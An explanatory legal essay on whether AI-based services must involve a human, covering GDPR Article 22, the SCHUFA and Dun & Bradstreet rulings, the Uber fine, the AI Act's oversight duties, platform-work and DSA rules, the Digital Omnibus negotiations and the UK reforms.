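# Should AI-Based Services Be Required to Involve a Human? Law, Accountability and Ethics

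## What it means to require a person in an AI-based service

Banks, insurers, employers, online platforms and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise people and to make decisions about them, such as who gets a loan, what a policy costs, whom a company interviews and whether a health insurer pays for a treatment. The European Union, the United Kingdom and some US states require organisations to involve a person in some of these cases. A duty of human involvement is a legal rule that a person must take part in what an AI system decides or advises, supervise the system, or be available to review its output. Lawmakers, practitioners and scholars disagree about whether such duties should exist, when the person should be involved, and what powers that person must have.

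A requirement that "a human must be involved" can mean very different things. Suppose, for example, that a self-employed electrician applies on her bank's website for €15,000 to buy a van. A credit-scoring system compares her data with the records of past borrowers, places her below the bank's cut-off and refuses her within seconds. It treats a seven-month gap in her income as a sign that her business is failing, but she was on parental leave during those months and now has a full order book.

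### Four forms of the duty

Under a duty of prior review, a loan officer decides the case, or confirms the system's output, before any refusal reaches the electrician. The officer can ask about the gap and approve the loan. This gives her a chance of having the mistake caught before it affects her, without her having to do anything or even know that a machine scored her. That protection is valuable if the officer really examines the case. But an officer with a long queue may simply approve whatever the system produces, a habit known as rubber-stamping, and she then gets the machine's decision without any real review.

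With review on request, the system refuses her and the refusal takes effect before she can have a human look at the case again. If the rule gives the reviewer the power to replace the decision, she can bring facts that were never in the file, such as proof of her leave, which prior review may not allow. But she has to learn that a machine decided, find the right channel, make her case and wait, while somebody else buys the van. Review on request also doesn't help people who don't suspect a mistake. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Bygrave (2000) imagined a borrower who is offered terms that look good to her by a fully automated loan service. The program has ignored details of her life that would have earned her a larger loan on better conditions, but she has no reason to complain, so nobody reviews the decision.

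Supervision means that a person monitors the running system and can intervene or stop it, but does not approve each output. At the bank, this might be a risk analyst who notices that the system rejects an unusually high share of self-employed people with a recent break in their earnings, and who suspends the model or changes the rule. The analyst may never open the electrician's file, so the electrician benefits only indirectly and possibly late, and less than later applicants do.

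Access to a person is the customer's right to speak to a human, not only to a chatbot or a telephone menu. She can call before or after the decision, and an employee can explain the refusal, correct a mistyped figure or tell her which documents to send. Unless another rule says otherwise, though, the employee has no power to change the outcome and might do no more than read her what is on the screen. A bank could fully meet any one of these four duties and fail the other three.

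### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe human involvement in terms of loops. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) names three approaches to oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the guidelines describe as often neither possible nor desirable. A human "on the loop" can intervene during the system's design and monitors it once it runs. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decides when and whether to use it. In the bank, these would be the loan officer, the risk analyst, and the committee that decides whether a machine should be refusing self-employed borrowers at all.

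People use these phrases loosely. "In the loop" can describe a worker who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining the terms by cause and effect rather than by the human's place in a loop. Their test is what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision can be made, the human is *constitutive*, a necessary part of the decision, which is what they think "in the loop" should mean. If the decision is made anyway, but the human could have prevented, modified or overridden it, the human is *corrective*, or "on the loop". They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective one to a switch.

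The test separates cases that look almost identical. A well-known scale of automation, which three human-factors researchers published in 2000, puts a computer that acts once a human approves at level 5 and a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux consider this small step on the scale a change in kind. If the bank's officer is off sick, refusal letters that need the officer's approval stay in the queue, while letters that go out at six o'clock unless the officer stops them are all sent.

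On this account, prior review lets a person block an output before it takes effect, and supervision lets a person stop the system. Baum and Laux distinguish interventions before an output takes effect, periodic checks that change how the system behaves in future, and limits set in advance. Review on request is also corrective, but it does not quite fit any of these categories because it reopens a single refusal after the letter has gone out. Access to a person fits the scheme only if the employee on the phone can change something.

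Someone who must click "approve" on every file, but does so without judgement, meets the definition of being in the loop and yet oversees nothing. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run corrective arrangement may protect people better than a perfunctory approval step. They read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 14 of the EU AI Act in that light. The wording of Article 22 concerns whether a human was present, while Article 14 requires effective oversight. Their conceptual argument, based on definitions and examples, shows that a person can be present without providing oversight, but not how often this happens.

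They also point to an awkward double role. The loan officer who signs each decision is often the only person placed to notice that the scoring model has gone wrong, so the bank is asking someone to monitor a process they are part of. After some years, the officer's own sense of what a risky borrower looks like may come from the scores. One remedy is to spread the job over several people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They divide it into three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight that enforces legal and contractual obligations. Baum and Laux also co-wrote this paper, so the two works do not count as independent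 support for each other. The paper's strongest warning is about an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Meaningful human involvement therefore requires a person with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The idea of restricting automated decisions by law came from France, long before today's AI. In the 1970s, a press report revealed SAFARI, a government project to link all the state's data on each citizen under one identifier. The scandal led to a data protection law. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) recounts that the government's 1976 draft restricted automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and that parliament extended the rule to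 private bodies.

The definitive text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) limits the use of automated profiles in decisions that involve assessing human behaviour. A court may not base such a decision on a profile of the person, and an administration or private body may not make the profile the *sole* basis. A judge therefore may not use the profile even as an aid, while a bank may use it if something else also counts. Article 3 adds a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against a person. Neither provision mentions a human reviewer, and the law leaves readers to infer that a person will supply the other grounds for a decision.

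French legislators were mostly worried about the future. According to Djeffal, in the parliamentary report on the bill they pointed to "crime coefficients" in the United States, acknowledged that human decisions can also be wrong, and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Few other countries followed. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, did not address the matter. Only the modernised version of 2018 gave people a right not to face a significant, solely automated decision without having their views considered.

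The Data Protection Directive of 1995 carried the French rule across Europe. Article 15 required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects or significantly affects them, if it rests solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave quotes the two reasons the European Commission gave while drafting it. One was participation, because people lose the capacity to influence an institution that judges them only by their "data shadow". The other was responsibility, because a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and an official may give it too much weight. Psychologists would call this second problem automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The two problems need different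 remedies, since giving applicants a hearing does not ensure that officials think harder about the machine's output, or the reverse. Bygrave also sees a concern for dignity behind the article. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) takes up that theme in its history of European rules on automated decisions.

Article 15 was weaker than it looks. It allowed exceptions, notably for contracts and for decisions authorised by statute. It also created a right rather than a ban. On Bygrave's reading, a state could comply by letting people object, so an automated decision would stand unless someone did. If our electrician had objected, the bank would have had to look critically at the criteria behind the refusal, but it could have kept them all. Bygrave sensibly insisted that a decision still rests "solely" on automated processing if a person signs it without actively assessing what the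 computer produced, so commentators were already aware of rubber-stamping a quarter of a century ago. In 2016 the EU carried the rule over into Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

### The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. It asked the group for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment, as Smuha describes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group published a draft of the guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders on the whole welcomed the practical character of the text, though the Commission was describing the reception of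 a project it had commissioned.

The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, meaning that it complies with applicable law, respects ethical principles and values, and works reliably both technically and in its social setting. The group considered all three necessary and none sufficient on its own, but it wrote mainly about ethics and robustness.

Four principles carry the ethical part:

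- *Respect for human autonomy*: people who deal with AI must keep the ability to decide for themselves, and the system should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them.
- *Prevention of harm*: AI should not cause or worsen harm, with particular care for vulnerable people and for situations where one side has more power or information.
- *Fairness*: benefits and costs should fall justly and without unfair bias, and people must be able to contest a decision and obtain redress, which presupposes that they can identify who is accountable for it.
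- *Explicability*: organisations should be open about what a system does and what it is for, and should explain its decisions, as far as possible, to those whom they affect.

From these the group derived seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

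Two of them matter most for the electrician. The first, human agency and oversight, requires that AI help people make informed choices, and it repeats the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects. Oversight may take any of the three forms, in the loop, on the loop or in command, so the group did not demand a person in every decision. But the less oversight a human can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance the group wanted. The second, accountability, requires that someone be responsible for the system and its outcomes before and after it goes into use. It calls for auditability (outsiders can examine the algorithm, the data and the design), reporting of negative effects, a record of the trade-offs the developers made, and accessible redress when things go wrong.

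The Guidelines are not binding, so the electrician cannot sue her bank for breaching them, and no authority can fine it for ignoring them. In July 2020, after a pilot phase, the group turned the requirements into a voluntary self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI. The Guidelines still give people a vocabulary for judging a service, and scholars have used it to analyse automated financial advice.

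### Lawful, ethical, accountable

People who argue about human involvement tend to treat three separate questions as one. One is whether the refusal was lawful, which depends on the law where the electrician lives and on what the bank did. If a statute requires a person to review the case and nobody did, the refusal is unlawful even if the score was accurate and the bank treated her kindly.

A bank might satisfy every legal duty and still act unethically, for example by treating parental leave as a sign of business failure or by giving reasons that no customer could understand or answer. Reasonable people can weigh the four ethical principles differently. Having a person review every file before a decision may serve a borrower's autonomy, but it may also keep other borrowers waiting for money they need.

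*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is narrower, covering only the legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. Involving a human often doesn't settle who is accountable. A bank can take full responsibility for a refusal that no employee ever saw, explain it and put it right. Two people may also sign a refusal when nobody can say why the score was low. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic research institute ZEW, complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody looks it over.

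There are three main positions in the debate. Supporters of a requirement argue that no one should face a decision with serious consequences unless a person has taken part in it or is available to reconsider it. Opponents of a general requirement argue that it adds cost and delay, and sometimes error, so the law should regulate how well services treat people and require a human only where one has been shown to help. A third group argues that an organisation should be able to count human review as a safeguard only if it can show that its reviewers catch mistakes and that the people affected can get wrong decisions changed.

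## What EU law already requires

Several EU laws require human involvement in some AI-based services, but none requires it in all of them. The laws differ in whom they bind and how much a person must do. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine takes alone. The AI Act requires people to supervise high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists for strict requirements, such as credit scoring of individuals. Newer laws on platform work and online platforms require people to make certain decisions or handle certain complaints. Article 22 of the GDPR applies most widely, binding companies and public bodies in nearly every field except policing and criminal justice, which a separate directive covers.

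### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 therefore applies only if there is a decision, no human had a real part in it, and its effect is legal or similarly significant. If any of these elements is missing, the rest of the GDPR still applies.

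Like the 1995 directive, the GDPR words this as a right, and lawyers argued for years about whether a company could automate decisions until somebody objected. The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretations bind national courts, settled the question in December 2023 by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which the person affected does not have to invoke. If the electrician's bank has no valid exception, it breaks the law by refusing her automatically, even if she never complains.

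The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, an explanatory paragraph that guides courts but creates no duties of its own, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The electrician's refusal is therefore about as clear a case as there is.

The word "solely" has caused more difficulty. Europe's data protection authorities, like Bygrave before them, do not accept rubber-stamping as human involvement. Under their joint 2018 guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where those authorities now sit together, later endorsed the guidelines. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case that drivers brought against Uber over blocked accounts. Uber said its employees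 had reviewed the suspected fraud, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic.

A genuine review takes the decision out of Article 22, so the rights that the article attaches to automated decisions no longer apply. If a competent loan officer studies the electrician's file and still refuses her, she cannot use Article 22 to demand that somebody else look at it.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a welfare benefit. "Similarly significant" is a vaguer term. Under the guidelines, whether an effect qualifies depends on how seriously the decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether the decision excludes people or discriminates against them. Decisions about access to credit, jobs, education and health services will often qualify,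 but most targeted advertising will not.

A company may still automate a serious decision if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. People must give consent freely, which makes it harder for a bank to rely on, because an applicant who has no other way of getting the loan has little real choice. The laws that authorise automated decisions vary by country, and recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what they may cover. Under any of these exceptions, a company can base the decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

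Most lenders will therefore rely on the contract exception, which requires automation to be "necessary". Under the guidelines, it is not necessary if the company has an effective and less intrusive way of reaching the same goal. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may still need a machine to draw up a shortlist. A bank that already employs loan officers will find it harder to show that automation is necessary for a €15,000 loan.

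A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The person has to ask for this review. The GDPR gives the bank one month to respond, or up to three if the matter is complex, and the bank normally can't charge for it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should assess the whole case thoroughly, including anything the applicant adds. The electrician has no right to a different result, however. Where a statute authorises the automated decision, the text of Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that statute, but the Court of Justice has treated human intervention as one of the minimum safeguards there too. Other EU laws give borrowers and insurance customers more specific rights to human intervention.

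### When a score is already the decision

Many banks buy credit scores from an agency instead of calculating them, which makes it harder to tell who decided. This was the issue in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), the judgment of 7 December 2023 that also settled the point about prohibition. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information to the companies that made the decisions.

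The Court disagreed. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include calculating the probability that a person will repay. The scoring was automated profiling because SCHUFA used personal data to predict how somebody would behave. As for the score's effect, the referring German court reported that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on its score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

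The judges wanted to close a gap in the rules on automated decisions. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, those rules would not require SCHUFA to give the borrower an explanation. They would require one from the bank only if its refusal was automated, and even then the bank couldn't give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

*SCHUFA* makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of an automated process. But the Court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank whose officers refuse nearly everyone below the cut-off is close to the facts of the case. If the officers approve a third of those applicants after looking at their accounts, the credit agency has a decent argument that its score did not determine the outcome. In cases between these two, lawyers will have to argue from how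 lenders behave, since a written policy that lets officers disagree with the score won't prove much.

The ruling also leaves credit agencies with few exceptions to rely on. An agency usually has no contract with the borrower, and the borrower has rarely consented to an automated decision. SCHUFA might still have relied on a German statute about scoring, but the German court that referred the case seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court. Human review is also awkward for the borrower, who may have to persuade both the agency and the lender, because a reviewer at the agency can correct a score but cannot grant a loan.

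### What the company has to explain

It is hard to contest a refusal without knowing what caused it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court considered how much that covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated check, had judged the customer not creditworthy enough. The agency resisted explaining its method in detail, citing trade secrecy.

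The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The company may be able to meet this requirement by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the outcome. For instance, the electrician's bank could tell her that the system counted seven months without income and would have approved the loan if it had counted two. She would then know what to send the reviewer.

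A company cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not replace this weighing with a general rule that excludes access. The Court made no exception for models that are hard to understand, which could become a serious problem for companies that use very complex ones.

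### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published a decision to fine Uber €824,990,000 over automated suspensions of drivers' accounts. This is the largest penalty yet under Article 22. Only Meta's €1.2 billion fine has been larger under the GDPR, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

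The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority (AP) took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. The AP found that this breached the prohibition in Article 22, and that Uber had also violated Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. It said Uber has since stopped the violations.

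Press reports give some idea of what triggered fraud suspensions. According to Stanciuc, the systems flagged drivers for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or for accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A driver might have an innocent explanation for either, such as a closed road, but the software suspended the account before anyone asked for it.

Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. It says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding about drivers with low ratings. If Uber can show that people really examined the permanent deactivations, it would defeat the most serious part of the case, but the temporary suspensions would remain. Their brevity matters mainly to whether their effect was significant enough, and a few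 days without income may be very significant for someone who lives from week to week.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being". It also reports that the fine was a little under half the GDPR maximum of 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber would be about €1.78 billion. Verdier's statement describes prior review, which Article 22 does not require in every case. A platform with a valid exception could suspend an account automatically and offer a human review afterwards, but it would have to show that the exception applied and that it had provided the safeguards.

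### Supervision under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of a system more than any single decision. The provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk AI system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise from foreseeable misuse. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

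- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that has bought a scoring model. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the system presents a serious risk, the deployer must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities.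 If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them.

This split is sensible because each side controls things the other doesn't. A software company can display the factors behind a score and include an override function, but it cannot stop a bank from giving each officer 200 files a day. The bank can hire more officers, but it usually cannot redesign a model it bought. A bank that develops a model for its own use has both sets of duties.

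The effect of these duties is less certain. Article 14 requires providers to give people certain abilities, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint people who can use them, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. The requirement on automation bias is especially modest because it concerns only awareness of the bias, and people can know about a bias and still have it.

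The Act comes closest to prior review in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

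Articles 14 and 22 can both apply to the same loan. Article 22 depends on whether a person had a meaningful part in the decision, whatever kind of software the bank used, while Article 14 applies if the system is high-risk, even when a human makes every final decision. If a loan officer decides the electrician's case after seeing an AI score, Article 22 may not apply, but Article 14's supervision duties remain.

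The two articles also differ in what she can demand. Article 22 can get her a human review of the decision to refuse her, but Article 14 gives her no right to one. Article 86 of the AI Act separately gives people a right to ask a deployer to explain the role of a high-risk system in a decision that significantly affects them. This right can apply even when a human made the final decision. Compensation for a wrong decision mostly falls under other laws, including those on data protection and product liability.

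None of these duties applies to the bank yet. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal in May. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts or toys. Credit scoring is one of the listed uses. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

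The Commission wanted the delay so that technical standards and other aids would be ready before companies have to comply. That is reasonable, because "effective oversight" is hard to build without some agreement on what it involves. But the delay also has a lasting effect. If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the requirements generally apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A scoring model that the bank introduces in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

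### Platform work and online platforms

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 22 for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Article 10(5) requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other equally detrimental decision. A human must therefore review the case beforehand, with no exception for contractual necessity or consent. The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees. If this rule had applied to Uber between 2018 and 2022, the company could not have defended an automatic suspension on the ground that it was short.

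Article 10 also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. This protection is unusual and practical, since an employee who fears for her job each time she overrides the system has no real authority. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers and involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation.

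Article 11 adds a review after the decision. Workers can ask a contact person to explain a decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a substantiated reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay adequate compensation.

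Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Unlike a regulation such as the GDPR, a directive generally does not bind private companies directly, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline can't rely directly on Article 10(5) against the platform. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and Article 22 of the GDPR protects the driver in the meantime.

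By contrast, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, lets online platforms remove a post or suspend an account automatically and requires human involvement only when the user complains. If a platform's filter mistakes a photographer's picture of a marble statue for pornography and suspends her account, the platform must give her reasons and tell her whether it used automated means. She then has at least six months to complain, free of charge, through its internal system. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide on her complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

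That wording is weaker than "taken by a human being". Staff who supervise complaint handling might not examine each complaint, and the DSA does not specify how much of the work may be automated. Platforms make millions of moderation decisions, so some automation is probably unavoidable, and a quick automatic correction of an obvious mistake would suit the photographer well. If the platform rejects her complaint, she can go to court or to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Small and micro enterprises are mostly exempt from the duty to run a complaints system.

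The DSA also gives users a modest right to reach a person. Article 12 requires online intermediaries to offer a point of contact and a choice of ways to communicate that don't rely solely on automated tools, so a chatbot can answer first but can't be the only option. As with the bank's telephone line, the law doesn't require the person who replies to have any power to reverse a decision.

### The fight over rewriting Article 22

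On 19 November 2025, alongside its proposed reform on AI, the Commission proposed a second reform, usually called simply the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reworded Article 22 so that it no longer began with a person's right. Instead, it allowed a company to base a significant decision solely on automated processing, but only on one of the existing grounds of contract, law or consent. It also changed the contract exception so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have taken it. It kept the right to human intervention after the decision.

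European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, objected that the new structure would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions (EDRi, 2026). The rewording alone changes less than this suggests, because "forbidden except in cases A, B and C" and "allowed only in cases A, B and C" permit the same decisions. The form still has some legal weight because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The Court of Justice also relied on the idea of a prohibition when it held that people need not object first. A new wording would give companies a chance to reargue both points.

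The change to "necessary" would have had more practical effect. At present, the electrician can argue that her bank employs loan officers and so doesn't need to let a machine refuse her without human involvement. Under the Commission's version, employing loan officers would no longer count against the bank. Any lender needs to assess credit risk before it signs a contract, so most automated lending could probably qualify as necessary. Borrowers would then have to rely on requesting a review.

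Business groups welcomed the clarification because they wanted to be sure that they could automate where the conditions of Article 22 were met, without having to prove that no employee could do the job. The Commission defended it as a matter of legal certainty. That defence has some merit, because the narrow reading comes from guidelines rather than the text, and a human could in principle take almost any decision that a computer takes. The exception would almost never apply if that possibility always ruled it out, but the word "necessary" would restrict very little if the possibility never counted.

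The member states were unwilling to change the structure of Article 22, and the Council's first draft kept it, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. In April the Council presidency, the government that chairs the negotiations, circulated a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, describes it as preserving the prohibition with limited exemptions and the rights-based nature of Article 22. But the compromise kept the Commission's idea that automation can be necessary without being the only possible way of taking the decision, and put it in recital 38.

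The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft of 21 May, contains the same idea. Under its recital 38, a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it, but if several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the less intrusive one. The bank would therefore compare its algorithm with other algorithms, but would not have to compare it with a loan officer. The draft keeps the form of the prohibition, as EDRi's side wanted, but gives business much of the substance it had sought. A recital is weaker than an article because it only guides interpretation, but courts do use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary".

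The final stage in the Council took longer than planned. Ambassadors examined a compromise on 7 October 2026 without adopting it, then agreed a negotiating position on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany had wanted a prior impact assessment and disliked parts of the cookie rules, so its vote may not have been about automated decisions.

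News coverage of the October position has concentrated on other subjects. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and mentions no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the April compromise having survived, but it does not establish the final wording, and May's recital 38 was only a draft. The Council's general direction disappointed some in business, including the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, which complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the reform had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

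Parliament has not adopted a position, but its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the reform as a whole, so the draft does not reliably indicate the outcome.

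Negotiations between Parliament and the Council can start only once Parliament has agreed its text. Duball (2026) reported on 23 November, in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, that Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped this would happen in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, expected the talks in Parliament to run past the February date often mentioned in Brussels. The 2016 text of Article 22 continues to apply until the two institutions agree and the new law takes effect.

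## How the United Kingdom and US states have legislated

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions, a change of the kind that the EU institutions are still negotiating. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and Article 22 of the UK version closely matched the European one until 5 February 2026. On that date the government brought section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* fully into force, replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies and public bodies may now let a machine take most significant decisions about people, as long as they provide safeguards that include human intervention.

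The United States has no general federal law on the subject, so states have written their own. Some cover automated decisions in many fields, while others cover a single kind of decision, such as firing a worker or refusing to pay for a treatment. The narrower laws tend to require more of the human involved.

### Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR

For ordinary personal data, the new articles no longer require a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify a solely automated decision. A company still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but it can now rely on its own legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the person affected. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change does not apply to decisions made before February.

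If our electrician applied to a British bank, she could no longer argue that it employs loan officers and so doesn't need to automate the decision. If the bank refused her, she would have much the same rights as in the EU. Article 22C requires the bank to give her information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The older approach survives for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. Under Article 22B, a company may automate a significant decision based even partly on such data in only two situations. One is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The other is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the processing also serves a substantial public interest. A commercial lender would struggle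 to show that public interest. A seven-month gap in income is not health data, but a bank that inferred a pregnancy from the electrician's account history could easily fall under the stricter rule.

Article 22B also rules out automation if an organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. An organisation using that basis does not have to weigh its interests against the individual's. Without the ban, a machine could take a serious decision about someone whose interests no person had considered.

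All of this depends on whether a decision is solely automated, meaning that there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful" and names only one factor that must be considered, which is how far the decision was reached by profiling, such as credit scoring. UK courts do not have to follow the EU Court's *SCHUFA* judgment, but under this factor they must consider a similar question about how far the score determined the decision.

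The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. If an officer could have stepped in but never looked at the file, the decision would not count as entirely automated, although a bank's decision would in the same circumstances. Police forces may withhold the usual information and safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect does not have to request this review and may never know about it.

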